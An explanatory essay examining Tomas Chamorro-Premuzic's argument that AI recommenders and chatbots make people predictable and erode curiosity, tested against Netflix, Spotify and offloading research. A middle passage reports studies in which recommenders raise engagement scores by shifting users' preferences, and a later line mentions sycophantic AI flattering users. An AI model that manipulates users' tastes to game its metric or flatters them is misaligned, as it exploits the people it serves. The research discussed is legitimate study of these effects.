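# Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic on AI, human predictability and independent judgment

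## Who Chamorro-Premuzic is and what he thinks AI puts at risk

Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic is an Argentine-born organizational psychologist who specializes in how personality and ability affect people's working lives. He is a professor of business psychology at University College London and Columbia University. His current employer, Russell Reynolds Associates (2025), credits him with 15 books and more than 250 scientific papers. In *I, Human*, which Harvard Business Review Press published in February 2023, he argued that the most important thing about artificial intelligence so far is how it changes the people who use it, making them more predictable, less curious and less able to judge for themselves.

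He has spent most of his career in personality assessment, the use of questionnaires and software to estimate how someone is likely to behave at work. He ran Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells such tests to employers, and in 2018 joined the staffing company ManpowerGroup, where he became chief innovation officer. Interviews about the book use that title, which is now out of date. On November 10, 2025, he became the first Chief Science Officer of Russell Reynolds Associates, a firm that advises companies on their leaders. The firm's profile page, *Dr. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*, still listed that post and both professorships in May 2026. He also co-founded Deeper Signals, which sells personality assessments to employers, and MyTrudy, a testing platform for job seekers.

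These companies earn at least part of their money by measuring people and estimating how they will perform. Chamorro-Premuzic therefore does not object to prediction in general, and he supports using algorithms in hiring. He objects instead to people letting software choose for them all day.

### A book from before ChatGPT

He already had a contract for a new book when the pandemic began. He told CTech, in *There is probably an 80% consensus that free will is actually overrated*, that during lockdown he was dealing with AI so much and with other people so little that he turned to AI's effect on behavior. In McKinsey's *In the ‘age of AI,’ what does it mean to be smart?*, he said he wrote most of the book during that period and was "heavily influenced" by it. OpenAI released ChatGPT only when the book was about to come out.

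According to the Publishers Weekly review of *I, Human*, the "AI" in the book is mostly the software inside search engines, social media and gadgets. Much of that software consists of recommender systems, which use data on past behavior to rank or select what a person sees. Netflix uses one to fill the top row of films, and YouTube uses one to pick the next video. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or code on request. Letting software choose a film is different from leaving the thinking and writing of a wedding speech to a chatbot, so a finding about the first may not hold for the second.

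Chamorro-Premuzic has made the argument himself in columns for the business magazine Fast Company. The aggregator QOSHE's page *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic* lists "Will AI make thinking extinct?" under July 2025. *How AI inhibits our curiosity, and what to do to regain it* (Chamorro-Premuzic, 2026) discusses the effect of instant answers.

Two more terms recur in this discussion. Datafication means turning behavior, such as clicks and choices, into records that software can learn from. When a listener skips a song after ten seconds, the streaming service records the skip and can use it to pick the next song, even though the listener never stated a preference. Cognitive offloading means shifting mental work onto an outside aid. A shopping list takes over some of the work of memory, a calculator takes over arithmetic, and a chatbot can take over much of the mental work that a person can put into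 words. People have always offloaded mental work, usually with good reason.

In its review, the IET, a professional body for engineers, quotes the sentence that appears alone before the book's table of contents: "This book examines the impact of artificial intelligence on human behaviour." O'Reilly's *I, Human* (2023) lists eight chapters. Chamorro-Premuzic makes his argument about predictability and independent judgment in chapter 6, "The Rise of Predictable Machines", and chapter 7, "Automating Curiosity". In chapters 2 to 5 he makes his other complaints, that AI distracts people, makes them impatient, feeds their biases and encourages narcissism. He calls for change in chapter 8, "How to Be Human".

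### The argument in five premises

Chamorro-Premuzic makes his case through examples and provocations more than in steps. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Platforms profit from predicting what people will do.
2. People save mental effort where they can.
3. They therefore tend to accept what a platform offers them.
4. Their choices become narrower and easier to predict.
5. Their curiosity and judgment, for want of use, weaken.

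On the business side, he starts from the fact that platforms need people to come back. In July 2024 he told the podcaster Lynn Thoman, in *How AI is Rewiring and Rotting our Brains*, that each visit adds to the record of a user's preferences. He had gone further in April 2023 on the World Economic Forum's podcast, saying that companies that sell predictions to marketers and investors have an incentive to limit the range of things people do, because that makes people easier to predict. He compared two friends, one so unpredictable that every birthday present is guesswork and another who always takes the same seat and orders the same dish.

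The comparison makes the incentive easy to understand, but it isn't evidence that companies act on it, and wanting to predict customers is a much weaker aim than wanting to narrow their behavior. In People Matters' *Should we worry about AI...or about humans?* he also pointed to the $100 billion that Google lost in market value after its chatbot Bard made a single error. That episode concerned investors' faith in a chatbot's accuracy, so it offers little evidence of what a forecast of someone's shopping is worth.

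Chamorro-Premuzic says the brain is there to make "very efficient, lazy decisions" that burn few calories. He told McKinsey that being lazy is smarter than having to work hard. He takes the slower route himself when choosing a film. He told CTech that he ignores Netflix's suggestions and searches for two hours, and by the time he has found something, it is time for bed.

Most people take the suggestion, and he thinks this is true of much more than films. He described AI to the World Economic Forum as a digital concierge that people let make decisions about music, dates, holidays and purchases. He adds that a short list of options also makes the choice easier to guess. To convey the scale, he told Thoman that the average person alive today will spend about 20 years online, seven of them on social media. But those 20 years include work, messages and maps, so the figure doesn't measure how often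 people follow a recommendation.

Predictability is how accurately someone can guess a person's next choice from given information and a given set of options. A barista who has served the same customer every morning for a year can guess the order well but would do far worse at guessing the customer's vote. Chamorro-Premuzic sees the same limit in software. Spotify predicts his music very well, he told People Matters, but each platform can predict his choices only within its own range, and he thinks the market has overestimated how well algorithms can predict people. He worries that recommendations based on past preferences are squeezing out unexpected choices and leaving few opportunities to make a mistake.

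In a passage of the book that appears in The Irish Times' *Self-awareness a key differentiator in a world of advancing AI* (2023), he also describes a feedback loop in which every spontaneous reaction to AI improves its predictions and contributes to "the sterilisation of humanity, making our species more formulaic". The same article reports his example that Italians have a reputation for being more sociable than Finns, but the difference is less visible on social media. This example, however, is about people becoming more alike, not more repetitive. A person could come to resemble everyone else without becoming more repetitive, or could repeat the same eccentric choices for life.

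Chamorro-Premuzic also thinks AI puts judgment and curiosity at risk. Judgment means weighing evidence and options to reach a conclusion one can defend. He often calls curiosity "learnability", meaning the desire to understand things beyond superficial answers. He told McKinsey that now that anyone can look up almost anything, there is little advantage in having knowledge and a great deal in asking good questions. But the same convenience removes a motive for asking, because people see no reason to learn something today if the answer will be there when they need it. He asked the World Economic Forum's listeners whether human intelligence was turning into a "latent dormant passive muscle".

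The muscle comparison leaves out what people do with the time and attention that offloading frees. Someone who uses them for something harder may lose nothing. Chamorro-Premuzic is aware of this but thinks most people do not use them that way. He told Thoman that workers who use generative AI in secret can save 30 or 40 percent of their time on a task and have no desire to use it to learn something new. He named no study for either part of that claim, and without it his argument does not show that offloading leads to decline.

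### Which parts are facts and which are forecasts

He says that he makes no predictions and speaks only of "what we have seen so far". That is a fair description of much of his argument. His claims about the platforms' business model, people's preference for saving effort and their habit of taking what is on offer are all about the present, whether or not his evidence supports them.

He also presents the narrowing of choices as something that has already happened, over roughly the decade before 2023. This is harder to establish because it is a claim about cause. It requires evidence that people repeat themselves more than they would have without recommender systems.

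Chamorro-Premuzic's warning that curiosity and judgment are weakening is partly a forecast. He is confident that people use their minds less in daily life, but he mostly leaves open whether their capacity to think is declining. When Thoman asked him what all the time online does to the brain, he answered "We don't know yet", which is much more cautious than her episode's title. He said people who predict ruined brains lack evidence, and he compared those who see no risk to early defenders of tobacco. His most far-reaching statement, about free will, is conditional. He told CTech that if decisions became so predictable that AI could make most of them, people would have to question their sense of choosing freely.

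### How this differs from other fears about AI

*I, Human* opens with warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk about superintelligent machines, but Chamorro-Premuzic worries about a more immediate problem. IEDP's review, *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic reveals how AI is changing the way we live*, contrasts his concern with fears of mass job loss and of machines ruling people, and quotes him as saying that humans have "managed to somehow automate ourselves and our lives".

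For machines to seize control, they must become very capable and pursue aims that conflict with human ones. Chamorro-Premuzic's scenario requires neither. It could happen with a mediocre recommender system if enough people follow it for long enough.

In an April 2023 conversation with the World Economic Forum, he was sceptical about AI's prospects. He called forecasts such as the loss of 300 million jobs "sensationalist and off", thought generative AI was overhyped, and doubted that it would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. He was talking about the fourth version of the model behind ChatGPT, and he wondered what version 14 or 15 might do. His main argument doesn't depend on this scepticism, because better AI would let people hand over more of their thinking and so make his worry more pressing.

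Chamorro-Premuzic expects technology to destroy some jobs and create others, and he told People Matters that the real risk is that too few people will have the skills for the new ones. In his account, people first reduce their jobs to routine and machines then take over the routine, whereas the usual account begins with a machine learning to do a person's job. The Irish Times reported that ManpowerGroup made a similar forecast at a World Economic Forum meeting in Davos. It said that people who keep learning are harder to automate, while those who focus only on improving their current performance end up with repetitive tasks that a machine could do better.

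### His own qualifications

Chamorro-Premuzic puts much of the blame on users. He told Thoman that it would be very easy to adjust the algorithms of Spotify, Netflix or Amazon to broaden people's tastes, but that people would then leave for services that gave them more of what they already liked. This is in tension with his view that companies deliberately constrain behavior, since customers who insist on the familiar don't need to be pushed toward it. Companies and users may both contribute, but the remedies differ because a rule for companies does little to change what users already prefer.

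He also rejects the idea of a contest between humans and machines. He told Thoman that AI is a tool people invented "to actually augment our humanity and our experiences", but warned that this result "isn't a given". On Microsoft's WorkLab podcast he discussed how AI could improve recruiting and decisions and free time for human skills. He told McKinsey that people making the best use they can of a smartphone are wiser and more adaptable than even a smart person of the 1960s. But he finds little sign of curiosity or creativity in what people do with their phones on a typical day. Psychologists who assess workers use the same distinction between maximum and typical performance, which explains how he can praise the technology and deplore its effects in one answer.

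Outcomes then depend on people's habits. He says habits are slow to break, but that spending hours online is itself a recent one, and that people will use the same tool differently. He likes to compare ChatGPT to fast food, which made cheap, low-quality meals available everywhere but also helped create demand for farm-to-table cooking.

Chamorro-Premuzic sounds more optimistic about AI in the interviews than in the book. Gayle Markovitz, who interviewed him for the World Economic Forum, told him she was surprised to hear such a positive picture after he had written something "quite negative", and Publishers Weekly found that he saw little psychological benefit in AI. The difference may be partly due to his goal for the book, which he told Thoman was to make people feel "a little bit ashamed, guilty or embarrassed" so that they would do something about it.

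## Predictability: how recommendations could make people more machine-like

Chamorro-Premuzic's main example of how software makes people predictable is a short list of options. He told Thoman that a system predicts a person's choice much better when it shows two or three things instead of a hundred, because it starts from "a baseline of 33%" and a little data can raise that to 50 or 100 percent. In *Lost in the Machine*, he gave the business journalist Siân Harrington a similar example, in which Netflix shows four films with "a million movies in the background".

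If the list has k options and people make a share a of their choices from it, someone who knows nothing about a person and guesses at random among the k options will be right a/k of the time.

| Options shown (k) | Share of choices made from the list (a) | Blind guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 17% |

When a list shrinks from 100 options to three, a random guess about what a person will choose becomes more accurate only because there are fewer options. The guesser has learned nothing, and the person's tastes haven't changed. If people ignore the list half the time and search for something else, the guess is right about one time in six.

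An accuracy figure therefore means little without the number of options. A forecaster who is right half the time with three options does 1.5 times as well as someone guessing at random. One who is right 10 percent of the time with a hundred options does ten times as well, and so knows far more about the person.

Real services are less extreme than his example. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) modeled the choices of two million Netflix users in the United States, who had about 7,000 titles available. Nearly all the viewing that starts from a recommendation comes from the first 100 positions on the homepage. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations account for about 80 percent of viewing hours. If *a* is close to that figure, a blind guess among the 100 titles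 would be right about 0.8 percent of the time. That is more than fifty times better than a guess across the whole catalogue, but far below 33 percent.

Zielnicki and colleagues also estimated that showing a title to an average viewer nearly tripled the chance that they would watch it. They then compared people who had a title among their recommendations with average viewers who did not. The first group watched it much more, but simply showing the title explained only 6.8 percent of the gap. Another 51.3 percent arose because Netflix had picked people who were more likely to watch it anyway, and 41.9 percent because it had picked people who respond more strongly than others to seeing it.

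These figures come from a model built by people who worked for Netflix, but its predictions matched the results of a five-week randomized experiment fairly well. The figures suggest that the short list matters less than Chamorro-Premuzic implies, and that Netflix's knowledge of people's tastes matters more.

### Four different claims

He told Harrington that an algorithm restricts the number of choices and also the range of behavior people would show if they used their imagination. He treats these as one thing, but a person can have a short list and wide tastes. His argument contains at least four claims:

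- People have fewer options in view. A viewer sees three films where there could have been a hundred.
- Their personal repertoire narrows. Over a year, the viewer watches fewer kinds of film than they would have without recommendations.
- Their preferences change for good. The viewer would now make the same narrow choices even with the whole catalogue laid out in no particular order.
- People grow more similar. Different viewers end up watching the same things.

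Any of these can be true without the others. If everyone is recommended the same fifty popular titles, people become more alike, but some will watch a wider range than before. If someone's range narrows but widens again as soon as the recommendations stop, their taste hasn't changed.

Chamorro-Premuzic makes the claim about lasting change most directly in *AI is making people think faster, not smarter*, an extract from the book. He writes that when an environment rewards one habit too much, people become "an exaggerated version" of themselves and their behavior gets harder to change. That passage is about impatience, though, and he supports the point with his own experience of moving between Argentina, London and New York. The claim about similarity appears in IEDP's summary of the book, which describes a culture of "standardization and sanitized monotony".

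### How the feedback loop works

Suppose a viewer picks a crime drama from a list of four films. The service records the choice, raises its estimate of how much the viewer likes crime dramas, and puts more of them on the next list. The viewer picks one from that list too, and the service counts it as further evidence of the same taste. But the service has only recorded choices among the films it showed, so if it never offers a documentary, it may never find out that the viewer would have watched one.

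Chamorro-Premuzic adds that the record poorly represents what people are capable of. He told McKinsey that most of what people do out of habit is "quite predictable and monotonous", and algorithms learn from this behavior.

The loop can also be slow to respond when someone's interests change. *PersonaAct* (2026) sent simulated users to the Chinese short-video apps Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou, then reversed their viewing habits. In one case comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 percent of the feed and music rose sharply, but several of the old categories remained. Because the users were simulated, the study can show how a feed reacts but not how it affects a person's tastes.

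Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give a technical argument in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender could gain by changing its users. If designers score a system on how accurately it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Users become easier to predict if their interests change, but also if people with unusual interests leave, which makes the audience more uniform even though no individual has changed.

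Whether a system exploits this depends on how its designers train it. If it learns only from the next click, training doesn't reward it for changing next month's audience. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service in which every article at the top of the page increased readers' interest in its topic. They ran it 20 times with ordinary training and 20 times with a method that trains many versions of the software side by side and keeps replacing the worst with copies of the best. The second method produced accurate predictions sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a change in training can make it worse.

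Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes could change over time. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. A recommender optimized for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by pushing users toward a single region of taste, while one optimized only for the immediate choice scored 5.71. The long-term system's users had come to like its recommendations, but judged by the tastes they started with, those recommendations scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-term system's.

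This gives Chamorro-Premuzic a better argument than his own. He says that companies profit from limiting what people do, which suggests a deliberate policy. In these simulations nobody needs to intend it, because the incentive comes from how designers measure success. But Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which the incentive would operate, and they wrote in 2022 that no one had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice, so the simulations are not evidence that Netflix or Spotify has changed anyone's taste.

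### What happens on real services

Netflix ran an experiment on its recommender between February and April 2025, with 8.56 million subscribers. One group kept the old version for 60 days while the other received every improvement as it came out. Aridor and colleagues report that people with the newer version watched 1.2 percent more distinct titles. They also relied slightly more on recommendations, which accounted for a 0.5 percent larger share of first plays. Their viewing was 1.2 percent less concentrated on a few big hits.

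Those numbers should not have risen together if relying on recommendations always narrowed people's choices. But the effects are small, and someone can watch more titles without watching more kinds of title. The experiment also compares a newer recommender with an older one, so it doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender. All six researchers were Netflix employees.

Their explanation is that a recommender with too little data about a title recommends popular ones instead. Better software can find the audience for a moderately popular film sooner, so it relies less on recommending hits. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

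Zielnicki and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommendations with other kinds of list. If everyone got the same list of the most popular titles, viewing would become 42.5 percent more concentrated. A simple version of the method Netflix used ten years earlier would make it 37.5 percent more concentrated. Even random recommendations would reduce concentration by only 2.5 percent. By these estimates, personalization makes Netflix viewers less alike than a list of the most popular titles would, which is evidence against the claim that recommendations make everyone the same.

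The claim about personal repertoire has better support. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) tested personalized suggestions on a "Podcasts to try" shelf on Spotify's home screen. The suggestions led people to listen to more podcasts, but each person's listening became less varied, while listening across all users became more varied. For these listeners, the results would support Chamorro-Premuzic's claim that people become narrower but contradict his claim that they become alike.

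Other research suggests the opposite. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes a study in which traditional algorithms made users more similar without much narrowing what each of them consumed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) calls the findings on diversity "often conflicting". It cites research in which individuals explore more while overall demand concentrates on fewer products, and work by Anderson and colleagues in which listening became less diverse over time.

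Some of the conflict may come from how researchers measure variety. A person whose feed contains sport, news and comedy looks open-minded, but may be watching the same sort of clip within each category. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* points out that broad categories can hide this narrowing. Lasting changes in preferences are even harder to detect, because researchers would have to remove the recommendations and see whether people's choices stayed narrow, which neither Netflix study did.

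Chamorro-Premuzic told Harrington that if you can't tell whether a person or AI wrote an email, this is partly because "the human has become very robotic". He cited no study of how people's emails have changed, and plenty of office correspondence was formulaic long before chatbots. Still, there is more reason to worry about similarity with chatbots than with Netflix's recommendations. Netflix gives different people different lists, whereas a chatbot may give thousands of people much the same wording for the same request. A fair test would compare how similar people's texts are when they write with and without AI suggestions.

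### Does being predictable make a person less free?

Chamorro-Premuzic makes his strongest claims when he extends his argument from predictability to free will. He told CTech that there is "probably around 80% consensus" in mainstream science that free will is overrated, without naming a survey. He added that he would wonder whether he still had any choice if an email program completed his sentences correctly 95 percent of the time. He told Thoman that if people choose their books, music and restaurants the way they choose from the top of Netflix, free will is "completely gone", but said in the same answer that people still have the power to resist.

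These statements don't fit together well. If free will is an illusion because biology and chance drive our decisions, as he suggested to CTech, then AI can't take it away. But AI could threaten autonomy, which means making choices for one's own reasons, with real alternatives in view. People can have more or less autonomy whether or not free will exists.

The email example also has the short-list problem, in its most extreme form. With a single suggestion, k is 1, so the accuracy is the share of suggestions that the writer accepts. If the writer accepts a passable phrase instead of thinking of a better one, the program counts as correct, even though it did not predict what they would have written on their own.

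Predictability by itself tells us little about autonomy. A committed vegetarian's friends know that she won't order the steak, but her choice is still autonomous. She knows the steak is on the menu, has reasons for refusing it, and would order differently if she changed her mind about those reasons. If another diner rolls a die to pick his meal, nobody can predict what he will eat, but he isn't autonomous, because he has no reason for eating it.

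Predictability, then, is a loss only if something has gone wrong with the person's reasons or alternatives. A short list of recommendations can restrict the alternatives. If a viewer would have chosen a different film from a longer list, and been glad she did, the short list influenced her choice. This matters less if she knows what else is available and can easily find it. If she has tried other things and likes a narrow range best, keeping to that range is no loss of autonomy.

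A change in preferences is harder to judge, because friends and teachers change people's tastes too, and we are often grateful to them. Carroll and colleagues faced this difficulty in defining an unwanted shift. They used the way tastes would develop under random recommendations as a stand-in for natural change, and accepted that a system that kept everyone's preferences fixed would also be wrong. A more practical test is whether the person would still accept the new taste after learning how it came about. Someone who discovered jazz through Spotify probably would, but someone whose feed had led them toward whatever kept them scrolling might not.

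People can become more similar without losing autonomy, since a million people can each have a good reason to watch the same film, though their shared culture would suffer. In The Conversation, two researchers at the Applied Ethics Center of the University of Massachusetts Boston argue that becoming predictable is also a significant personal loss for people who like being unpredictable. That is a reason to mind becoming predictable even if one still chooses freely, but it has less force for people who are happy to be steady.

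People can also lose options when others act on predictions about them. NAB Amplify summarizes a Wired essay arguing that respecting people includes recognizing that they can change. An employer who rejects an applicant because software predicts failure gives that person no chance to prove the prediction wrong. The applicant still has the same reasons for wanting the job, but the employer has removed the option. This objection applies to the hiring algorithms Chamorro-Premuzic supports at least as much as to the film lists he criticizes.

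### Who is responsible for the narrowing

Chamorro-Premuzic told Thoman, "The bias is not in the AI, the bias is in the human brain." He expects that users would leave a platform that tried to broaden their tastes. If he is right, the companies are giving users what they want, and users are mainly to blame for how it affects them.

But he was imagining recommendations that people "don't like or want", and there are gentler ways to broaden someone's taste. Aridor and colleagues found that viewing hours rose by 0.37 percent when Netflix's newer recommender moved away from the biggest hits. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that even random recommendations would cut engagement by 16 percent, though they think the loss would probably be larger because people would stop trusting the list. They also cite research linking varied consumption to long-term satisfaction, which would give a company a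 commercial reason to offer variety.

His argument also takes people's preferences as given. If a feed has helped to form someone's taste for the familiar, the company can't use that taste as proof that it is only meeting demand. How much feeds shape taste is unknown, so this point weakens his defense of the companies without showing that they are to blame.

It is also unclear whether users could solve the problem by trying harder. In the simulations in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), very active users and users with narrow interests had the most difficulty getting the system to show them something different. The researchers concluded that effort alone was not enough. Real users have other options that the simulations left out, such as closing the app or asking a friend.

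Companies decide how their software measures success. Carroll and colleagues trained a version of their long-term recommender that lost points for pulling users away from their original tastes or from the way those tastes would have developed under random recommendations. Its engagement score fell about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, but that was only about 8 percent below the score of the system that aimed at the immediate choice. Judged by users' original tastes, its score rose from −0.08 to 6.21. A real company might lose more or less engagement, but its users can't make that trade-off themselves. People may accept a short list because they prefer to save effort, but that doesn't make them responsible for how the company designed it.

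## Curiosity and judgment: what happens when machines supply the answers

A film recommendation leaves the viewer to watch the film and decide whether it was any good, but a chatbot can supply the opinion too. Chamorro-Premuzic thinks this puts curiosity and judgment at risk because the brain avoids effort where it can, so easy answers remove the reason to learn, and people get worse at thinking when they stop practicing it.

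### From saved effort to lost ability

In *I, Human*, Chamorro-Premuzic was mostly worried about speed. In the extract about thinking faster, not smarter, he cites research that found people who look up information instantly on Google retain less of it in the long run and are worse at remembering where they found it. He also explains that experts can trust their intuitive judgments because they have spent thousands of hours practicing, while most people online react just as fast without that practice.

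After ChatGPT's release, Chamorro-Premuzic extended his argument from looking things up to thinking in general. On Robin Pomeroy's podcast for the World Economic Forum in April 2023, he said that people could no longer define themselves by "I think, therefore I am" if machines did most of their thinking. He uses the sentence as a statement of what makes humans special, and he worries that people will think less. René Descartes, the 17th-century philosopher who wrote it, was looking for something he could not doubt, and he concluded that his own doubting proved he existed, even if everything else was an illusion. A chatbot doesn't threaten that proof, because someone who delegates every email can still doubt and so still knows that she exists.

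He took this further in July 2025, in Fast Company's *Will AI make thinking extinct?* Thinking uses a lot of energy, so people rely on mental shortcuts, and generative AI now offers the easiest one. He compares this with our bodies, which evolved for hunting and gathering but now spend much of the day sitting. Thinking could likewise become something people do only by choice, much as office workers go to the gym.

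The comparison describes the temptation well, but researchers had to show that sitting was harmful. In 1953 Morris and colleagues found that bus conductors, who moved about all day, were much less likely to die of coronary heart disease than the drivers, who sat. Nobody has yet followed large groups of people for years to see whether those who delegate their thinking get worse at it. Mental skills may also be more specific than physical fitness. Someone who stops doing long division will get slower at it, but she won't necessarily get worse at judging a politician's promises.

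His argument also depends on what people do with the time they save. He told Thoman that productivity rose between 2000 and 2008 and then stagnated because people wasted the saved time on social media. The dates fit that explanation, but a global financial crisis began at about the same time, and he gave no reason to think social media mattered more.

He isn't consistent about how much people still need to know. He told McKinsey that knowledge now brings little advantage, but he told Thoman that people need deep expertise in one or two areas to catch AI's mistakes. The second view is more plausible, and it makes the lack of practice more serious. A junior accountant who has never prepared a set of accounts will struggle to notice when a chatbot has prepared them wrongly.

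### Does a quick answer end curiosity?

Chamorro-Premuzic told McKinsey that the curiosity he calls learnability takes "a hungry mind" that digs for the causes of things. In his May 2026 column on how AI inhibits curiosity, he describes curiosity as an itch that uncertainty triggers and learning relieves. He argues that chatbots leave people less motivated to explore because they immediately give a confident, ready-made answer.

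But answers are supposed to satisfy curiosity. A woman who asks why the sky is blue and gets a good explanation in three seconds loses something only if a slower search would have led her to other questions. The neuroscientist Anne-Laure Le Cunff makes this argument in The Straits Times' *Why AI summaries pose a danger to learning* (2026). She writes that more than 60 percent of Google searches in the United States now end without a click, so people no longer stumble onto pages they weren't looking for.

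That figure includes people who wanted a train time and had nothing to explore. A chatbot also makes follow-up questions easy, so a quick answer could lead to more questions. Chamorro-Premuzic accepts this possibility. In *3 Superhuman Talents AI will not replace*, Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar (2023) warn that ChatGPT can satisfy intellectual hunger for a while, as fast food does, but they also describe AI tools as seeds for more original curiosity.

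In the book, Chamorro-Premuzic cites figures on curiosity, but they don't show that AI reduces it. Children's curiosity peaks at the age of four or five and then declines, which was true long before chatbots. He also notes that only 15 percent of the questions people ask Google are new. But a teenager who asks how vaccines work is curious even if millions of people have asked before her.

A direct test would give some people instant answers from AI and make others search for them. Researchers would then give everyone more material and count what they looked up without being asked. If the people given instant answers still explored less weeks later, the effect would be more than temporary. In *The Curiosity Paradox*, Mishra and Danah Henriksen (2026) argue that sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them, may undermine learning, but their argument is conceptual and they did not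 test it in an experiment.

### Four ways to think less

Complaints that AI stops people thinking can refer to at least four outcomes, and each needs a different kind of study.

| Outcome | Example | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort on one task | A manager lets a chatbot draft a memo | Timing people, or asking them, as they do the task with and without AI |
| Uncritical acceptance | She sends the memo with a wrong figure in it | An experiment that plants errors and counts how many people catch them |
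| Failure to learn a skill | A trainee who has always used AI can't draft a memo alone | Random assignment to practice with or without AI, then a test without it |
| Loss of a skill already held | A manager who used to write good memos no longer can | Testing skilled people before and after long use of AI, alongside similar people who did not use it |

People use tools to save effort, so saving effort isn't a harm in itself. A manager can let a chatbot write the first draft of a memo and still check every figure herself. She can also miss an error today and still be able to write the memo herself tomorrow. Chamorro-Premuzic moves quickly from saved effort to lost ability, but a person can save effort for years without losing a skill if she keeps using it elsewhere.

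### Effort and trust at work

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI. In Sosnovskikh's summary, workers reported less effort across six kinds of mental activity, including analysis and evaluation, with the largest reductions in recall and comprehension. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more.

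This supports the claim that people save effort. But the workers were describing their own thinking, and people can't always tell how hard they have thought. The link with confidence could also be harmless if people trust a chatbot most on tasks it does well, because those answers need less checking. Lev Tankelevitch, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that people may review AI's output less critically when they think little is at stake.

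One sales representative in the survey said they had little time to think about the results because missing a daily quota could mean losing their job. Chamorro-Premuzic blames the brain's tendency to save energy, but the employer's quota seems at least as important in this case.

Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a survey of 666 people, examines how AI use is related to cognitive offloading and critical thinking. Because the study is correlational, it can't show whether AI weakens critical thinking or people who dislike thinking critically use AI more. Even if AI were the cause, a single survey couldn't distinguish someone who had lost a skill from someone who had never learned it.

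In January 2026 Shaw and Nave used the term "cognitive surrender" for uncritical deference to AI. IE University describes the skill that protects against it as noticing when you are about to accept an answer instead of evaluating it. Following advice doesn't by itself show surrender, because sensible people follow good advice too. An experiment therefore has to give people both right and wrong AI answers and test whether they treat them differently.

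Surveys suggest that people who rely on AI do notice some of its mistakes. Time (2026) reported on a study by the AI company Anthropic that drew on more than 80,000 responses. Nearly half of the lawyers mentioned encountering AI's unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI improved their decisions. They can't report errors they missed, so the study doesn't show how often they accepted a wrong answer.

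### What happens when the help stops

The best evidence about learning comes from randomized experiments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar while the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

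The AI already had the solutions, and typing "answer?" was enough to get one, so a more capable model would probably have made little difference to the result.

| Task | People analyzed | Solved, after AI / without AI | Skipped, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

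The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. The rule removed about 26 percent of those working alone and only 3 percent of those with AI, so more of the weakest problem solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

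The lower scores are better established than the loss of persistence, because people solved fewer problems after AI help in all three experiments but skipped significantly more in only two. In the reading experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text in that time.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked without AI. Copying answers may therefore lower scores, but participants chose how to use the AI. The 12 percent who said they had not used it at all solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the group that never had it. Since neither group had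 help, that gap probably reflects who chose to ignore the AI. Similar self-selection could explain part of the difference between those who copied answers and those who asked for hints.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Someone who gets used to answers in seconds may find ordinary work slow, which makes asking the AI again more attractive. People who never struggle through a problem also don't find out what they are capable of. Either reason would explain how saving effort now leads people to think less later, which Chamorro-Premuzic's argument depends on, but the experiments did not test either one.

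The sessions took about 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately afterwards, so it is not known whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Participants also received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by skipping, and some may have been annoyed that the AI had disappeared. A student who gives up on fractions in an online task where results don't affect pay might work much harder before an exam.

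People who had worked alone also had more practice by the time they reached the final problems. Their higher scores show that AI can interfere with learning, but not that it destroys skills people already have. The experiments also did not measure curiosity, because a person can persist with a dull problem out of duty or skip it because she is more curious about something else.

Liu and colleagues cite two other, longer experiments with similar results. In one, high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. In the other, a randomized trial, undergraduates showed lasting declines after AI-assisted coursework.

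The closest evidence on the loss of an existing skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who performed colonoscopies at several centers and raised the concern that exposure to AI had weakened the doctors' skills. Because these doctors were already trained, the study is more relevant to Chamorro-Premuzic's warning than a test of people practicing fractions. But it was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Other medical researchers use the term "never-skilling" to describe what happens when trainees rely on AI before learning to do the work themselves.

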